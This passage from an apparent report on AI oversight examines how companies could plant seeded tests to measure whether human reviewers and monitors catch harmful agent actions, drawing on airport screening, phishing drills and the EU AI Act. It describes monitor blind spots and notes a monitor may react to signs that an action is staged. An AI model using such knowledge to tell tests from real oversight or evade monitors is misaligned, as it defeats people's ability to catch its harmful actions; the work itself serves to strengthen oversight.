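These figures treat every test as independent, but one reviewer's results tend to be correlated because a careless reviewer will miss many tests. If each reviewer takes m tests and the correlation between their results is ρ, the number of tests needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 tests per reviewer and a correlation of 0.05, the number nearly doubles, so detecting a fall from 90 to 85 percent would take about 1,330 tests, or 67 reviewers, in each group. Members of the same team may also have similar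 habits, which would raise the number further. It is therefore better to spread the tests across many reviewers and teams than to concentrate them on a few.

A company could also collect results faster by planting tests more often. If 3 percent of the actions people read are tests, they will see 300 tests in 10,000 actions. If only one in 1,000 is a test, they will need to read 300,000 actions to see as many. But people may do better when tests are common, so the quicker trial could overstate their performance.

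### Rare things are easier to miss

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes Wolfe's original experiment on rare targets, in which people missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect and have found it in radiologists and airport screeners as well as students.

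*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more willing to answer that nothing was there, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, so the average may be exaggerated. Most of the studies that made targets rare still included one in 2 to 5 percent of images, so we can't use them to estimate how many harmful actions people would miss if only one action in 100,000 were harmful.

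Seeded tests make harmful actions seem more common, which may improve the reviewer performance they are meant to measure. Any improvement is a real benefit while the company keeps planting tests, but if it stops after the trial, reviewers may catch less than the results suggest.

The benefit may also be limited to the kinds of harm the company plants. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a T or an O among similar shapes. Each letter appeared in 10 percent of the ordinary displays. The researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that always contained a target, and they showed the students where it was after they answered. When all the extra targets were the same letter, students found more of that letter in the ordinary displays but no more of the other one.

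An eye-tracking experiment suggested why. When the researchers added the extra displays, people looked first at shapes resembling the letter that appeared most often in those displays, but they didn't inspect more items. A company that always plants leaked passwords may therefore teach its reviewers to look for leaked passwords. It should plant many kinds of harm and hold some kinds back until late in the trial to test whether reviewers catch kinds they haven't seen before.

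Planted targets can also make people raise more false alarms. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested whether one reader with planted targets could replace two readers without them. The participants, who were not radiologists, searched for simulated tumours. Planting raised the share of images with a target from 4 to 44 percent. In the more realistic of two experiments, people with planted targets found more of the real ones but also raised more false alarms, and they were no better at telling images with a target from images without one. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study of seven possible remedies, in which only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues found no such increase, so planted targets don't always raise false alarms,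 but a company has to measure whether they do.

### Fake weapons in X-ray images

Airports also run seeded tests, inserting fake weapons into the X-ray images that screeners check. The system records whether the screener responds, and the screener learns immediately whether the threat was fake. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests, which 728 screeners took at a European airport over four years. About 2.9 percent of bags had a fake threat added to their X-ray image.

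The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught the item in 79 percent of 1,184 tests. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had nearly 50 percent higher odds of catching the item. But screeners caught a larger share of the planted images than of the real items, so someone who scores 90 percent on planted images will probably catch fewer than 90 percent of real threats. The scores are more useful for comparing groups or following changes over time.

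A company could use both methods. Placing a fake alert in a reviewer's queue is like inserting a threat into the X-ray image of a bag, since it tests only whether the reviewer recognises the danger. In a covert test, a real agent would carry out a harmless version of an attack, which would test the monitor, the alert system, the staff on call and the shutdown procedure together. Fake alerts are easier to run, so the company could use hundreds of them, along with a smaller number of staged attacks to check whether results on the fake alerts predict results on the attacks.

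Judging individual reviewers would take far more tests than comparing groups. In the first half-year, screeners needed 93 planted images each before their scores reached a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 percent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. In the last half-year, they needed 189. Experts recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, for decisions that affect someone's job. Reaching 0.9 in the last half-year would have taken 728 images, more than any screener saw.

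Scores became less informative partly because more screeners approached a perfect score, which shrank the differences between them. The screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the images, although the airport replaced at least a tenth of the images each year. Buser and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations. A company whose reviewers improve during a trial would have the same problem unless it saved some new tests for the end.

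Planted images can also show fatigue within a shift. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for airport security research, described a study in which screeners' performance fell after ten minutes when their workload was high. A company could look for such a decline by spreading tests across the day.

Most of the screeners in these studies looked at every bag themselves. Someone who reads a monitor's alerts is more like a screener who examines the bags that set off an automatic explosives detector. Maguire and Dunn drew up a test plan for that setting for American aviation authorities. The test was meant to show whether planted threats would improve and maintain screeners' ability to tell real bombs from false alarms.

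### Fake phishing emails

Companies also send their employees fake phishing emails, which imitate attempts to steal passwords or install malicious software. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues studied ten such emails sent over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of a large California healthcare organisation. Some emails fooled only 1 or 2 percent of recipients, while others fooled more than 30 percent. Training people who clicked lowered the average failure rate by only 2 percent.

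The choice of email therefore mattered far more than the training. A company that sent difficult emails in January and easy ones in June would see a large improvement even if nobody had learned anything. A company that compared its reviewers before and after installing a monitor could be misled in the same way if the tests had changed in the meantime, so all three groups need the same tests during the same months.

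In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun followed 14,773 employees of another company for 15 months and gave them a button for reporting suspicious emails. Employees didn't report less over time, so a long series of tests doesn't have to wear people out. Even those who used computers most reported only 22 percent of the fake emails they received. But about 10 percent of the reports came within five minutes and 30 to 40 percent within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimated that if an attack reached 100 employees, the company would get 8 to 25 reports, the first probably within five minutes.

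Many inattentive people can therefore detect an attack quickly if they all receive it. Usually, at most one person sees a dangerous command from an agent, so a company can't count on the same effect. It would have to measure how quickly that one person responds.

Half of the employees who fell for a fake email saw a page explaining their mistake and offering training. Surprisingly, they went on to make more mistakes than the rest. When the researchers later surveyed employees, 43 percent of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe. This safety measure may have made people less careful, but Ho and colleagues found a small benefit from training, so the effect isn't consistent. Reviewers who keep learning that a dangerous action was only a test could likewise start to assume that every dangerous action is a test.

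The experiment also had a flaw that a company could easily repeat. The employer put warnings on some of the fake emails but not on real emails that its filter flagged as suspicious, so employees could have learned that a warning meant the email was a test. In a trial of a monitor, alerts about seeded tests have to look exactly like alerts about real actions.

### Estimating what everyone missed

Seeded tests cover only the harms that someone thought to imitate. To estimate how many real harmful actions went undetected, a company can use capture–recapture, a method from ecology. Ecologists catch, mark and release some animals, then catch a second group and use the share that is marked to estimate the size of the population.

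Suppose people find n₁ harmful actions, the monitor finds n₂ and both find b of the same ones. If they detect actions independently, the estimated total is

n₁n₂ / b.

In the report's first example, people found 20, the monitor found 70, and 14 were found by both. This gives an estimated total of 100, so about 24 went unnoticed.

The estimate is too low if people and the monitor find the same cases easy, because the overlap then makes both look more thorough than they are. Chen and Howe cite research in which a second searcher tended to miss the same targets as the first. In Anthropic's tester study, the true total was known, so the size of the error can be measured. The testers caught 143 commands, the classifier caught 937, and both caught 137. The formula gives a total of 978, which implies that both missed 35. They actually missed 110, even though their misses were only weakly correlated.

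The method fails if people review only what the monitor flags. The monitor has then already caught every harmful action they find, so the formula implies that it missed none. The estimate is meaningful only if some people review a random sample of actions without seeing the monitor's verdicts. Harmful actions are so rare that this sample would need to be very large, unless the company concentrated on riskier kinds of work.

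Seeded tests can help correct the bias. In Anthropic's study, the formula's estimate was only about a third of the number of commands that both had missed. If a company's own tests showed the same shortfall, it could multiply its estimate for real actions by three. This correction works only if the tests resemble real harmful actions. A kind of harm that neither people nor the monitor can recognise won't appear in any of the counts, so the company should treat even the corrected figure as a minimum.

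### Can reviewers spot the tests?

If seeded tests look artificial, reviewers may catch them but still miss real problems. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which screeners judged about a third of one airport's planted images to be unrealistic. A company can make its tests more realistic by building them from records of real incidents. It can then mix old tests with old alerts and ask reviewers to tell them apart. If reviewers do much better than chance, the tests need replacing. The monitor may also respond to signs that an action is staged, so the people who write the tests should not share them with the people who tune the monitor.

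Reviewers can also warn each other about tests. The company can't prevent this entirely, but it can vary the tests and spread them over months. It needs to keep only their timing and content secret. Reviewers can know that the company runs tests, just as the airport's screeners knew about the planted images.

A more serious danger is that someone dismisses a real attack as a test. Reviewers should therefore respond to every dangerous action as if it were real and learn that it was a test only after deciding what to do. Buser and colleagues mention a related risk at airports, where screeners may wrongly assume that a bag is safe after the machine indicates that it contains no planted image. The covert tests help counter this assumption because some bags do contain real items.

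Reading the tests takes little time, but halting an agent can interrupt hours of work, and frequent tests can be stressful. Ho and colleagues cite studies that found stress and fatigue among employees who took part in phishing drills. In other interviews they cite, employees said they valued the drills, though people who disliked them may have been less willing to talk. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores. In a company, penalties for missed tests could encourage reviewers to halt too much work or to share what they know about the tests. Reporting results by group would reduce this pressure, and individual scores would mean little with only 20 tests per person.

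### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act doesn't require a trial like this. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while those systems are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output, stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias. The article doesn't require companies to measure whether overseers catch errors or how quickly they intervene.

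Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that awareness of automation bias is a weak requirement because it doesn't necessarily prevent the bias. In Skitka's flight-simulator experiments, explaining the bias to people didn't reduce the number of events they missed. The requirement also falls on the company that provides the system, while the company that uses it sets reviewers' workloads and shift lengths. A regulator would find the requirement hard to enforce because proving that someone relied too much on a system usually requires knowing the right decision. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the Act's technical standards should refer to current research on automation bias.

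Seeded tests would partly solve the enforcement problem, because the company knows the right decision in advance. The World Economic Forum article argues that rules should require people to show that they can override a system. A regulator could ask for seeded test results as evidence.

Article 14 does require a second check in one case, before anyone acts on a match from certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must confirm the match separately, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Separation matters because experiments on shared checking found that people often loafed less when they couldn't see a partner's verdict. But the article doesn't require anyone to test whether two people catch more errors than one.

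These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk systems inside regulated products, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as August 2, 2028. Many coding agents will probably fall outside the rules even then, because the Act classifies systems mainly by their use.

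Companies could run these tests without waiting for the law, but no AI company or outside evaluator appears to have published a trial that follows seeded tests from an agent's action to a person's decision to stop it. OpenAI could start with its new rule, which has two 30-minute limits, by staging a harmless attack at 3 a.m. and checking whether anyone had paused the agents by 4 a.m.
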